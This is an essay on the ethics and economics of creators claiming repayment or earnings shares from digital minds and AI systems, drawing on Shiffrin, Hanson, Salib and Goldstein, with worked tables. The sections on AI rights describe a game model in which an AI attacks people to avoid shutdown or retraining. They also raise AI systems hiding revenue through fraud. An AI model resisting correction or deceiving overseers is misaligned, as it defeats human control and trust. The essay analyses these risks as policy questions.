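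The argument's weakest point is its scope. If every ordinary burden counts, all parents owe damages to their children, including happy ones. People also accept that parents may impose some burdens, such as piano lessons, for a child's benefit. Shiffrin's defenders can answer that a parent who insists on piano lessons is looking after a child who already exists and needs a guardian, whereas nobody needed to be created. That answer is reasonable, but it supports a duty to provide for children more clearly than a duty to compensate them for an ordinary life. Even the modest version of the argument makes a creation debt harder to defend, because a creator who demanded repayment would be adding to the burdens they had already imposed without consent, and would collect the money themselves.

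Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, apply a similar idea to machines. They argue that AI systems that matched humans in reasoning and in capacity for joy and suffering would deserve similar moral consideration. They also examine the objection that an AI owes its existence to its maker. In their example, someone builds such a robot for $1,000 and spends $10 a month to maintain it. Two years later, the owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot that it should be grateful for the time it has had.

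Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the story of Ana and Vijay, who happily raise a son for eight years, then decide they would rather spend the money on a boat. When they can't find anyone to take him, they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay for his upbringing until he was 18. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the robot's case is close to it. The son may in some sense owe his parents his existence, but that is "not a callable debt". A creator who demands repayment could argue that the indebted person would otherwise not exist, but Ana and Vijay could say the same of their son.

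This establishes more about killing than about money. A creator who asks for 5% of a digital mind's income for ten years doesn't threaten anyone's life, and someone could condemn Ana and Vijay but still think that grown children should help pay for their own upbringing.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's next argument, which has more bearing on repayment, is that people who deliberately create such an AI take on special duties to it. The creators must support it, or at least send it into the world with "a fair shot of leading a satisfactory existence", and should not give it features that would make it miserable. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) extends the idea to other forms of artificial life and compares a creator's duties to those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet.

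If a creator must give a digital mind a start in life, charging for it seems to mean charging for something the creator already owes. Parents cannot bill their children for food, though they may keep a minor's wages while they support the child. On this view, a claim on earnings is hardest to justify when it continues after the support has ended.

Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that the comparison with parents has limits. A newborn needs many years of care, but an AI might have mature judgment from the start. They think an employer's relationship with an employee would usually be too weak a model, though it could fit an AI that can support itself and willingly joins someone who did not create it. A digital mind that could earn its living on its first day would need less support than a child, so its creator's duty might end sooner, and the creator might have a better case for recovering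 some of the cost.

### Would they have agreed?

A creator can answer these arguments by saying that the new person would have agreed if anyone could have asked. Surgeons rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they operate on unconscious patients.

Shiffrin gave four reasons why hypothetical consent works less well as a justification for creating a person than for operating on a patient who can't consent. The patient may die if the surgeon waits, whereas nobody is harmed if a person is never created. The burdens of a life can be very severe. A person who dislikes being alive can't escape life without great hardship. Finally, the surgeon can find out what the patient values, perhaps from the family, but before creation there is no particular person to ask about.

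Hypothetical consent has a further problem as a basis for debt, because being glad to exist is different from accepting the terms. In the table, a child whose parents take 50% keeps 50 and might be glad to be alive, but the same child would also have been glad to be alive with 94. Being glad to be alive is compatible with both shares, so it cannot show that either is fair.

A stricter test would allow only terms that the new person would have accepted after bargaining. Suppose that creating a digital mind costs $100,000, the creator would go ahead for a repayment of $110,000, and the mind will earn $1 million. A mind that wanted to exist might agree to repay $110,000 or $600,000, depending on how hard each side could bargain. Imagining the negotiation doesn't settle the amount, so someone still has to decide how to divide the gain, for instance by limiting the creator to costs and a modest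 return.

The creator of a digital mind may be able to overcome Shiffrin's fourth difficulty by choosing what the mind will value. The creator could then predict quite accurately that the mind will approve of its debt, but the prediction would be poor evidence that the debt is fair. Schwitzgebel and Garza's later chapter, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, warns against the temptation to build AI with a ready-made desire to "cheerfully sacrifice itself" for its creators.

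In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it, and that creators should design and treat AIs so that they are likely to approve of having been created. But they don't think consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult. If employers want obedient workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into a huge exploited class whose members had all consented. Bostrom and Shulman also want people to avoid creating minds that will probably have miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to have been created.

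That last proposal treats approval as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right for debts as well. A new mind's agreement is better evidence of fair terms if the mind could have refused them. In a draft book, *Humanlike* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should be able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them. A creator who followed this advice would have to offer terms that the mind was willing to keep.

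## Robin Hanson's loans to copied minds

*If Uploads Come First* (Robin Hanson, 1994) describes a future in which a person who is about to be copied decides whether the copy should begin life in debt. That person can agree to the debt before the copy exists, whereas a child cannot agree to anything before it exists.

Hanson imagined that people would learn to emulate human brains before they learned to build an equally capable machine from scratch. He called these emulations uploads, and later ems. A copy of an emulation has all the skills of the original, so it can start work at once without a childhood or training, but somebody has to buy the hardware it runs on.

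### A copy that starts in debt

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, job and spouse, and the copy would have to start from scratch. Hanson thought she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. For its life to be worth living, the copy's wage, plus interest on whatever wealth it starts with, must cover some minimum standard of living.

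If the wage is high enough, the copy can start with less than nothing. Hanson called this a "negative initial endowment". The copy borrows the price of its new brain and body and repays the loan from its earnings. If m is what the copy needs to live on each year and r is the interest rate, the largest debt it can carry is

(wage − m) / r

In a footnote, Hanson added that the money could come from the original or anyone else, and that the arrangement might share more risk than a simple loan, "more like a joint investment". Such an investor would hold equity in the copy's human capital, as an ISA funder does in a student's. Hanson did not propose a percentage, an income threshold or a payment cap.

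### Does the original's consent bind the copy?

The original consents before the copy exists. The two minds are identical at the moment of copying, so the copy remembers considering the debt and accepting it. The lawyer can judge what her copy will value by asking herself, while parents have to guess about their child.

The original and the copy then have different experiences and become less alike. That alone does not release the copy from the contract. People change a great deal over a 20-year contract and still have to keep it, and the copy is as much a continuation of the mind that agreed as the original is.

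The unequal terms are a better reason for doubt. One continuation of the lawyer keeps the home and the spouse, and the other gets the debt. If she knows she will remain the original, she may accept terms for the copy that she would refuse for herself, especially if someone pays her for each copy or she is the lender. A fairer test is whether she would agree without knowing which of the two she would wake up as. Suppose she has $300,000 in savings and the copy will owe $200,000. If she didn't know which she would be, she might give the copy $250,000, which would leave each of them with $50,000 after the copy repaid its loan. Hanson wrote only that she "may or may not prefer" to transfer some of her wealth.

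How quickly copies diverge matters for long debts. Hanson expected members of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from one another, including in their values. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he leaned towards treating copies as separate individuals because they would diverge quickly, though he thought nobody should be very confident about this. His opponent, the bioethicist James Hughes, agreed, except for copies so tightly networked that they never developed separate identities.

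Hanson later emphasised what copies have in common. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), all the copies of one person form a clan. Its members trust each other more than identical twins do, and it handles finance and liability as a unit. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argued that competition could favour groups of copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a copy would probably honour the original's promise for a long time, but its loyalty would not show that the terms were good for it. If a copy does diverge, the original's consent is strong evidence of what the copy will accept in its first year, but much weaker evidence of what it will accept in its twentieth.

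### Copying until nothing is left over

Suppose a copy needs $20,000 a year to live, its hardware costs $200,000 and lasts indefinitely, and lenders charge 10%. The copy borrows the $200,000, pays $20,000 a year in interest and never repays the principal. At a wage of $60,000, it has $20,000 left each year after interest and living costs. It could pay the interest on a debt of up to $400,000, twice what it needs to borrow.

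The lawyer therefore has reason to approve another copy, and then another. Each one competes for the same work, so the wage falls.

| Wage | Living costs | Interest | Left over | Largest debt the copy could carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| $35,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | −$5,000 | $150,000 |

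Copying stops at $40,000, where the largest debt a copy can carry equals the price of its hardware. Most people might refuse to be copied on these terms, but Hanson pointed out a few willing people would be enough, provided they could not band together to keep wages up. Many of the other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of the same person.

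Because a copy can borrow to pay for its hardware, the number of copies depends on whether the next one can cover the interest on its loan, not on how much the originals have saved.

### What happens after a bad year

A copy earning $40,000 has no income to spare. Suppose its income drops to $30,000 for one year and then recovers. The table compares a fixed loan with two contracts that require no payment on the first $20,000 of income.

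| Contract | Paid in the bad year | Left to live on | Owed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loan | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Income-contingent loan | $10,000 | $20,000 | $210,000 |
| Share of all income above $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | No balance |

Under the fixed loan, the copy must default or live on half of what it needs. The income-contingent loan lets it meet its needs that year but adds the missing $10,000 to the balance. Interest is now $21,000 a year, and the copy can pay only $20,000 of it even after its income recovers, so the debt grows to almost $226,000 over the next ten years. The copy can stop this growth only by earning more than $40,000 a year. Under the share contract, the investor simply receives $10,000 less. A threshold at the living minimum therefore moves the loss to the investor only if the contract doesn't add the unpaid sum to a balance.

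Default is more dangerous for a copy than for a student, because the lender can take back the hardware it runs on. Hanson described copies that run out of money and have to be "evicted" from their brains and bodies. A copy with a saved backup could run again later if someone paid for it. Hanson expected competition to favour minds that saw such an ending as little worse than forgetting a drunken party. A mind that did not see it that way would have good reason to want a contract under which one bad year did not lead to default.

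The share contract also has a drawback, because fewer copies would exist under it, though each would be safer. If one year in ten is as bad as this one, with income a quarter below normal, an investor who still wants an average return of 10% will not finance copies once the normal wage falls below about $41,000.

It also creates severe moral hazard. Equity works tolerably well while copies are scarce but badly once copying has removed the surplus, because the investor needs a larger share as wages fall. At a wage of $60,000, the investor needs half of the income above $20,000. At $50,000 it needs two-thirds, and at $40,000 it needs all of it, at which point the copy gains nothing by working harder and loses nothing by earning less until it reaches its living minimum.

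A threshold also cannot provide money that the copy has not earned. A copy with an income of $10,000 and living costs of $20,000 would owe nothing but still be $10,000 short. It might reduce its costs by running more slowly, since Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, but it would then also have less time to work.

### The borrowers that lenders would look for

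Hanson expected investors to seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values". People with extreme values, in his sense, value life even when it is hard and will work for very little, so they can put more of any given wage towards repaying a loan.

Suppose three equally good lawyers are willing to be copied, but the first lawyer's copies would need $30,000 a year to live on, the second's $20,000 and the third's $10,000. With the same hardware and interest rate, their copies could work for wages as low as $50,000, $40,000 and $30,000 respectively. At a wage of $40,000, the third lawyer's copies could keep paying interest through the bad year described above. Lenders would prefer to finance them, and the wage would fall until nobody else's copies could cover their interest.

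Everyone in this example consents, but the person who asks for the least sets the terms for the whole profession. Hanson noted that investors could speed up the process by using drugs or even torture to change people's values and rerunning the experiment from the same starting point. He did not advocate this and suspected it was unnecessary because people already varied enough.

Copying would also reduce adverse selection, because a lender considering the thousandth copy of a lawyer can look at how the other 999 have done. But the copies' similarity also makes their loans harder to pool. A lender with a thousand copies of one lawyer could lose on all of them at once if demand for contract law fell, or if the lawyer's mind had a fault that appeared only after decades of work.

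Hanson suggested two ways to discourage default. Lenders could refuse credit to anyone whose fellow copy had purposely defaulted, or they could lend to a whole family of copies jointly. The law would have to permit either approach. Refusing credit makes more sense for copies than for human siblings, because one copy's decision to default on purpose is evidence of what the others would do in its place. But it also punishes copies that have done nothing wrong, and one copy's behavior becomes weaker evidence about the others as they diverge.

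Joint loans would recreate the problem Yale's cohorts had. If 100 copies owe $20,000 each per year and five stop paying, the other 95 must each pay an extra $1,053, which none of them has at a wage of $40,000.

### Debt or ownership

Caplan (2016), an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks most emulations would effectively be slaves. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and employers could choose docile people. They could also run a few dozen copies of a mind under threat to find out how much it can do, then demand the same of every other copy. Caplan doesn't believe emulations would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans. If they might be conscious, his argument implies that the original's consent would do very little to protect the copies.

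Caplan was replying to *The Future of Slavery* (Hanson, 2016), a review of research on slavery. Hanson compares an owner's full control over a worker with milder arrangements, including one in which the worker owes a debt or a percentage of income but mostly chooses their own job and home. He argues that full control suits simple work such as picking cotton, but that most emulations would have complex jobs in which motivation matters. For those jobs, he writes, "Debt should be good enough."

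The example supports Hanson's view of the employer's incentives. Someone who bought the hardware and kept a copy as a slave would collect its wage minus its living costs. At a wage of $60,000, the owner would collect $40,000 a year, twice what a lender gets. At $40,000, the owner would collect $20,000, the same as the interest on the loan, and would also have to pay for guards. But at that wage the copy gains nothing financially from being a borrower, because it pays the lender as much as an owner would have taken. It can still choose its work, which matters.

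Hanson's own earlier prediction partly supports Caplan's point about selection. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson found little sign that employers or slaveholders had put much emphasis on docility, but in 1994 he had expected lenders to prefer pliable people. A lender that chooses borrowers for their willingness to accept hardship does not need to threaten them.

### Where the repayments go

Half of each copy's $40,000 wage goes to whoever financed it. Hanson thought these payments could make ordinary humans richer even though copies would drive down human wages. A human lawyer whose wage falls from $60,000 to $40,000 would break even by owning $200,000 of shares in firms that lend to copies at 10%, because the shares would return $20,000 a year.

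Hanson's remedy for people with no savings, who would otherwise get nothing, was to sell fractions of their future wages in advance and put the money into mutual funds. This is an income share agreement used as insurance against a fall in wages. People would have to sign it early, because a buyer who saw the fall coming would pay much less. Hanson recognised that many people might not do this and would later ask politicians to rescue them. In that case, he preferred a tax on emulations to a ban on copying, though he noted that the tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Counted the same way, interest on the loans also takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

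In their debate, Hughes objected that most people had little confidence that they would end up better off, and wanted minimum wages, redistribution and limits on copying. Hanson replied that his paper was mainly a forecast, and that any law that raised emulations' wages a lot would prevent most of them from existing. He considered that a serious loss because he thinks it is good to create lives worth living, while Hughes thought that only people who already exist have rights. In the example, raising the wage from $40,000 to a minimum of $60,000 would leave each copy still made $20,000 better off, but the copies that employers would hire only at a lower wage would never exist.

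### Terms that a copy might set

The terms are much kinder in the *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (DataPacRat, 2015), a piece of web fiction written as a 2040 user guide to LoadBear, an emulation of a man who died in 2028. Anyone may download and run a copy for free on four conditions. They must not impose an "unreasonable instantiation-debt" on the copy for the cost of starting and running it. The copy must have a reasonable chance of paying off its debt, or else go free. They must not torture it, and they must let it contact at least one outside party from a list that includes the Government of Canada.

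Other clauses deal with problems that Hanson left open. If the user pauses a copy, interest and payments should stop until it runs again. Other copies are not liable for its debts, and a user who tries to make them pay must free the copy and take over the debt. A user who runs out of money must also free the copy, though LoadBear does not expect another emulation to give up its own life to honour a contract.

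DataPacRat doesn't define a reasonable chance of repayment, but the story's prices show what it might involve. Renting hardware for a copy costs about $7,000 a year. A copy that works half of its hours at $2 an hour earns $8,760, which leaves $1,760. If it spent its first year learning a trade, it would owe $7,000 for that year's hardware. At 10% interest, it could clear the debt in a little over five years. At 25%, it would need about 23 years, and at a slightly higher rate it would never finish. If its pay fell to $1.60 an hour, it would barely cover the rent and couldn't repay anything.

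Hanson's copies are in that last position once the wage reaches $40,000, because they pay interest forever and still owe $200,000. Under LoadBear's terms they would have to go free, so no lender would finance them. Copying would stop at a higher wage if the loans had to be fully repaid within a set time.

| Time allowed to repay $200,000 | Yearly payment | Wage at which copying stops | Copy's yearly surplus once free |
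|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, interest only | $20,000 | $40,000 | Never free |
| 20 years | $23,492 | $43,492 | $23,492 |
| 10 years | $32,549 | $52,549 | $32,549 |

The last column assumes that the wage doesn't change after the copy repays the loan. A 20-year limit would raise the wage by less than a tenth and eventually leave each copy with more than twice what it needs to live on. But one mind can't impose such a limit on the market. If LoadBear's copies insist on it and another person's copies accept permanent debt, that person's copies will take the work at $40,000.

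LoadBear's consent is also weaker than that of Hanson's lawyer. Each new copy starts from the mind as it was when he died and learns from a script that the conditions are in force. Earlier copies agreed to those conditions, but the new one doesn't remember doing so. DataPacRat relies on incentives instead. The user can slow down or delete a copy that refuses to work, and each copy wants LoadBear to be known for keeping his word so that people keep running him. A copy that keeps part of its earnings also has a reason to do more than the minimum.

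The right to contact outsiders is meant to let copies report users who break the terms, but it works only if the copies want to do so. Hanson gave Hughes the example of a businessman who needs 10,000 workers where hardware costs $1 a year per emulation and the legal wage is $100. By secretly copying himself, he could cut his yearly costs from $1 million to $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies would presumably not report him, so Hanson thought the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently.

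## A developer's share of an AI system's earnings

Hanson's copied minds can take out a loan and keep whatever remains of their wages. Today's AI systems can do neither, because the law treats them as the property of the companies that make them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue people who harm them or take what they own. An AI system with these rights would keep what it earned, so its developer would need another way to recover the cost of building it, such as a share of the system's earnings.

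### The case for letting an AI system keep what it earns

The proposal covers AI systems that can plan and act as well as a person, can predict how people will respond to them, and have some goals that people do not share. Salib and Goldstein argue that it would benefit humans, mainly by improving safety. They do not claim that such systems can suffer or that they deserve rights for their own sake.

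If an AI system shares 40% of a company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system cannot achieve its own goals once the company switches it off or retrains it, so it has reason to resist, and people have reason to stop it before it can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had if both had held back.

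A promise not to delete the system would not reliably prevent this. The company could keep its promise and still give almost all of its computers to a newer system. Trade works better in the model because both sides gain from it. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computer time. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges bring in more than a successful attack would.

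This result depends on the parties valuing future gains highly enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before because it comes later, even an unlimited number of exchanges is worth only 3,000 in total, which is not enough to make trade better than a successful attack. Larger gains from each exchange would restore the result. Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would not restrain a system powerful enough to defeat people with almost no loss to itself.

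The Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion essay, makes an economic case for AI rights by comparing AI systems without rights to serfs. Workers who keep nothing of what they produce have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and their owner may stop them from taking the job where they would be most valuable. OpenAI, for instance, would be unlikely to let its best system work for Anthropic. The essay cites research which found that abolishing serfdom raised Russian industrial output by 39% to 86%. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a developer may be able to train an AI system to work hard for nothing, which owners could not do with serfs. The essay responds that developers cannot yet control a system's goals that precisely.

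The essay accepts that these rights would cost people something at first. If AI systems ended up consuming half of everything, people would gain only once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without the rights. That would take about 72 years if the rights raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, and less than 11 years if they raised it to 10%.

Some supporters of AI autonomy add a moral argument. If parents engineered a child to serve them, and rewrote the child's wishes whenever these differed from their own, almost everyone would object. These supporters think an AI system with equally rich preferences would have the same complaint, whatever it was made of. They accept that people might end up with a much smaller share of the world's wealth, provided the change was peaceful and left them well off. On this view, a developer has to justify taking any of the system's earnings,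 whereas Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that the arrangement keeps the peace and makes people better off.

### Fifteen percent until a cap

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview, Filan raised the objection that companies would have little reason to spend heavily on a system if they could not profit from it. Salib agreed that this could happen under a law that simply gave rights to every system above a certain level of ability. Companies might stop building such systems, move to another country, or build systems that were less able to act on their own. Filan remarked that listeners who feared AI might count this as a massive benefit.

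Salib then sketched an alternative based on OpenAI's former cap on its investors' returns. A system would owe its creator perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until the investors had made 100 times their money, and nothing after that. The Windfall Trust essay also suggests that developers could receive "a share of their creations' earnings", but doesn't give a figure.

Salib's version resembles an ISA with a payment cap but no income threshold or time limit. Suppose a system cost $1 billion to create and owes 15% of its revenue until it has paid twice that cost. The claim ends once the system has taken in $13.3 billion. The table assumes the same revenue each year, with payments made at year-end.

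| Yearly revenue | Yearly payment | Developer recovers its cost | Claim ends | Developer's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $150 million | Year 7 | Year 14 | 11.5% |
| $5 billion | $750 million | Year 2 | Year 3 | 48% |

A system with revenue of only $100 million a year would pay $15 million a year and take 133 years to reach the cap. It would probably be obsolete long before then, and the developer would lose most of its investment.

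Such failures explain why a developer would want a high cap. If one system in four succeeds and the others earn nothing, a developer with a cap of twice the cost recovers $2 billion of every $4 billion it spends. But under a cap of 100 times the cost, even the system with $5 billion in revenue would pay for 133 years. Salib pointed out that OpenAI's cap had not put investors off. OpenAI has since replaced its capped returns with ordinary shares, so its example now supports his argument less.

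A share of revenue also doesn't account for the system's running costs. A system with $1 billion in annual revenue and $900 million in running costs would have $100 million left but owe $150 million, and the shortfall would bankrupt it. Applying the share only to revenue above running costs would protect the system, as an income threshold protects a student. It would then pay $15 million a year and keep $85 million, but the developer would need 133 years to collect the full $2 billion.

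### A tax on trade that ends

Filan pointed out that the developer's share works like a tax on every transaction. Suppose a customer will pay up to $100 for a task that costs an AI system $90 in computing. Any price between $90 and $100 would benefit both, but if the developer takes 15% of the payment, the system keeps at most $85 and turns the job down. The $10 of value the job would have created is lost, and the developer earns nothing.

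Filan thought that a cap might solve this problem, because the tax would eventually fall to zero. It also helps before then. A system that is sure to reach the cap will pay $2 billion in total whatever it does, so paying $15 on an extra sale today saves it $15 at the end. At a discount rate of 10%, the real cost of the extra payment depends on how far away the end is:

- For the system with $5 billion in revenue, it is about $3.40, so the system accepts the job.
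- For the system with $1 billion, it is about $10.80, so the system still turns the job down.
- For a system that will never reach the cap, it is the full $15.

As with Australia's student loans, the tax therefore discourages work most among those least likely to finish paying.

Salib accepted that the developer's share would prevent some transactions, and said this mattered for safety as well as growth. The share makes each trade worth less to the AI system, so a system that was almost indifferent between trading and attacking might choose to attack. In the model, if the developer took 15% of the system's gain from each exchange, the system would need 1,961 exchanges instead of 1,667 to gain more from trade than from a successful attack. A 15% share of revenue would take more than 15% of the gain, because revenue is measured before subtracting the system's costs.

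### Dividing the cost among copies

So far, the example has treated the system as a single payer, but a developer can run thousands of copies of it. Each of Hanson's copies borrowed the price of its own hardware, whereas the $1 billion here pays for training, which the developer does once for all copies. If each of 1,000 copies had to pay the full $2 billion cap, the developer could collect $2 trillion for a system that cost $1 billion to train.

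An equal division avoids this, but the result depends on the number of copies. The table assumes that each copy earns $100,000 a year and pays 15% of it.

| Number of copies | Cap per copy | Time for a copy to reach its cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2 million | 133 years |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | 13 years |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | 7 weeks |

When the first copy starts work, nobody knows how many copies the developer will eventually run. If the developer caps its share at $2 million for each of the first 1,000 copies and later runs 9,000 more on the same terms, it can collect up to $20 billion. If it charges the later copies nothing, the first 1,000 pay the whole amount. A fairer rule would recalculate the cap as the number of copies grows and refund those that had paid too much. The copies could not decide how many to run, because Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce.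 They fear that unlimited copying would let AI systems outnumber people and upset the balance that makes trade attractive.

The copies could instead share one cap of $2 billion. The claim would end after about 13 years with 10,000 copies, or 16 months with 100,000. Copies that earned more would pay more, and a copy that earned nothing would delay the end for the others without increasing the total owed. These terms would be gentler than those for Yale's cohorts, whose debts grew with interest.

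However, sharing the cap removes most of the incentive it gave a single system. When one of 10,000 copies pays an extra $15, the claim ends sooner for all of them, but that copy's own later payments fall by only a fraction of a cent. Each copy faces the full 15% tax until the claim ends, unless it cares about the others' earnings as much as its own.

It is also hard to say what counts as a copy. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve someone's internet connection. These could be 18 agents or one. Dividing a creation cost by 18 makes little sense if most copies exist for only 20 minutes.

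Arbel and his co-authors suggest counting companies instead. They propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. A digital certificate would show which AI systems could act for it. The law could make an A-corp responsible for paying the developer's share, however many copies worked inside it. The copies would share one set of accounts, so the company would benefit from reaching the cap sooner. The law would still have to stop copies from moving profitable work to a second A-corp that owed nothing.

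### The developer's bargaining power

Salib defended the share with a version of the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position in society. Salib said that an AI system behind the veil would rather exist and repay the cost of its creation than never exist. Like other appeals to hypothetical consent, the argument supports some repayment but doesn't settle the amount. If the developer could count on $5 billion a year in revenue and would accept a 12% return, a cap of about $1.16 billion would be enough to get the system built.

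Under a cap of twice the cost, the developer also gains by overstating what it spent, because every extra dollar raises the cap by two dollars. It could include failed training runs, or computers it will reuse for the next system. An independent auditor could catch some of this, but someone would first have to decide which costs count toward a given system.

The developer also shapes what the AI system that pays it wants. Salib told Filan that a government could probably still require particular methods in a system's initial training. A company could use that training to make the system prefer the company's services or regard a 30% share as fair. The company might also keep a system just below the level of ability at which it would gain rights.

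Computing power gives the developer its greatest advantage. Salib and Goldstein note that humans currently own all the computers, and a newly independent system may be able to get computing power only from the company that built it. When Filan suggested that AI systems might have to buy liability insurance from their makers, Salib warned of a similar danger. He said a single seller could charge monopoly prices because a system's willingness to pay for its freedom would be "astronomical". A system can work without insurance if the law allows it, but Arbel and colleagues write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run".

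Suppose a system has $1 billion in yearly revenue and could rent its computers for $600 million in a competitive market.

| | Competitive market | Maker is the only supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $600 million | $850 million |
| Developer's 15% share | $150 million | $150 million |
| Left for the system | $250 million | $0 |
| Left once the share has ended | $400 million | $0, if the maker raises its price again |

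The share is 15% in both columns, but in the second the developer takes everything above the market cost of computing. The extra $250 million a year does not count towards the cap, and the developer can raise its price to $1 billion once the share ends. Such a system legally owns its earnings but cannot keep any of them. A rule that counted everything above the market price towards the cap would help the system only until it reached the cap.

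A system could escape by moving to another supplier, but it would need the right to take its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI system should own both its weights and the computers it needs, as rights that nobody can take away and that it cannot sign away.

This would end the system's dependence on its maker, but someone would have to buy the computers. If they cost another $1 billion, the total cost would double to $2 billion and the cap to $4 billion. The system with $1 billion in revenue would pay its share for nearly 27 years instead of 13, though it would no longer have to rent computers. A lender would have no more security than someone lending to a student, because it could not take the computers if the system stopped paying.

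The developer can also compete with the system that owes it money. Filan observed that each system would have a limited shelf life if companies kept building better ones. Suppose a system earns $5 billion in its first year and half as much in each later year. Its total revenue will stay below $10 billion, so it will pay less than $1.5 billion and never reach the $2 billion cap. Meanwhile, the developer collects a share from the newer system that took the older one's customers. Salib thought that people might want an early system to promise not to improve itself rapidly, and that the system might ask them in return to stop building ever more capable rivals.

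### Objections to the rights, and another way to pay developers

On the online forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people can still produce some things at a lower opportunity cost than AI systems can. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes because doing them herself would take half an hour, in which she could earn $500. An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein concede that this does not hold if the system is short of something people also need, such as energy.

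The developer's share would do little to spread the wealth. The system with $5 billion in revenue finishes paying its developer in less than three years, and its payments go to investors, not to the public. The Windfall Trust essay proposes taxing large fortunes whether people or AI systems hold them. But Salib and Goldstein warn that governments could tax AI systems so heavily that their rights would mean little, and such a tax would be added to the developer's share.

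Some critics doubt that a system with its own goals would obey the rules. If owning property helps it achieve those goals, owning property and committing undetected fraud may help it more. The developer's share would give it an early reason to cheat, and it could hide revenue by exchanging services with other AI systems instead of taking money.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a system with wealth has something to lose, so governments can fine it for breaking the law and require it to record how it uses its computers. The fines would have to be large. Under a 15% share, a system that hides $1 billion in revenue saves $150 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion to make hiding the revenue unprofitable on average.

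A-corps could also be used to reward developers, although Arbel and his co-authors designed them to establish who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. A developer that owned the A-corp could take its profits without a fixed percentage or a cap. If the A-corp had $1 billion in annual revenue and $600 million in annual computing costs, the developer would receive $400 million a year and recover its $1 billion in two and a half years. In the time the 15% share would take to reach its $2 billion cap, the developer would collect about $5.3 billion, and it would still own the company.

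This would remove the objection that nobody would pay to build such systems, but the system would no longer own what it earned. Arbel and his co-authors expect AI managers to run an A-corp carefully because they can use its money and computers to pursue their own goals. Withdrawing all the profit weakens that incentive, and an owner who leaves half the profit in the company to preserve the incentive gives up $200 million a year.
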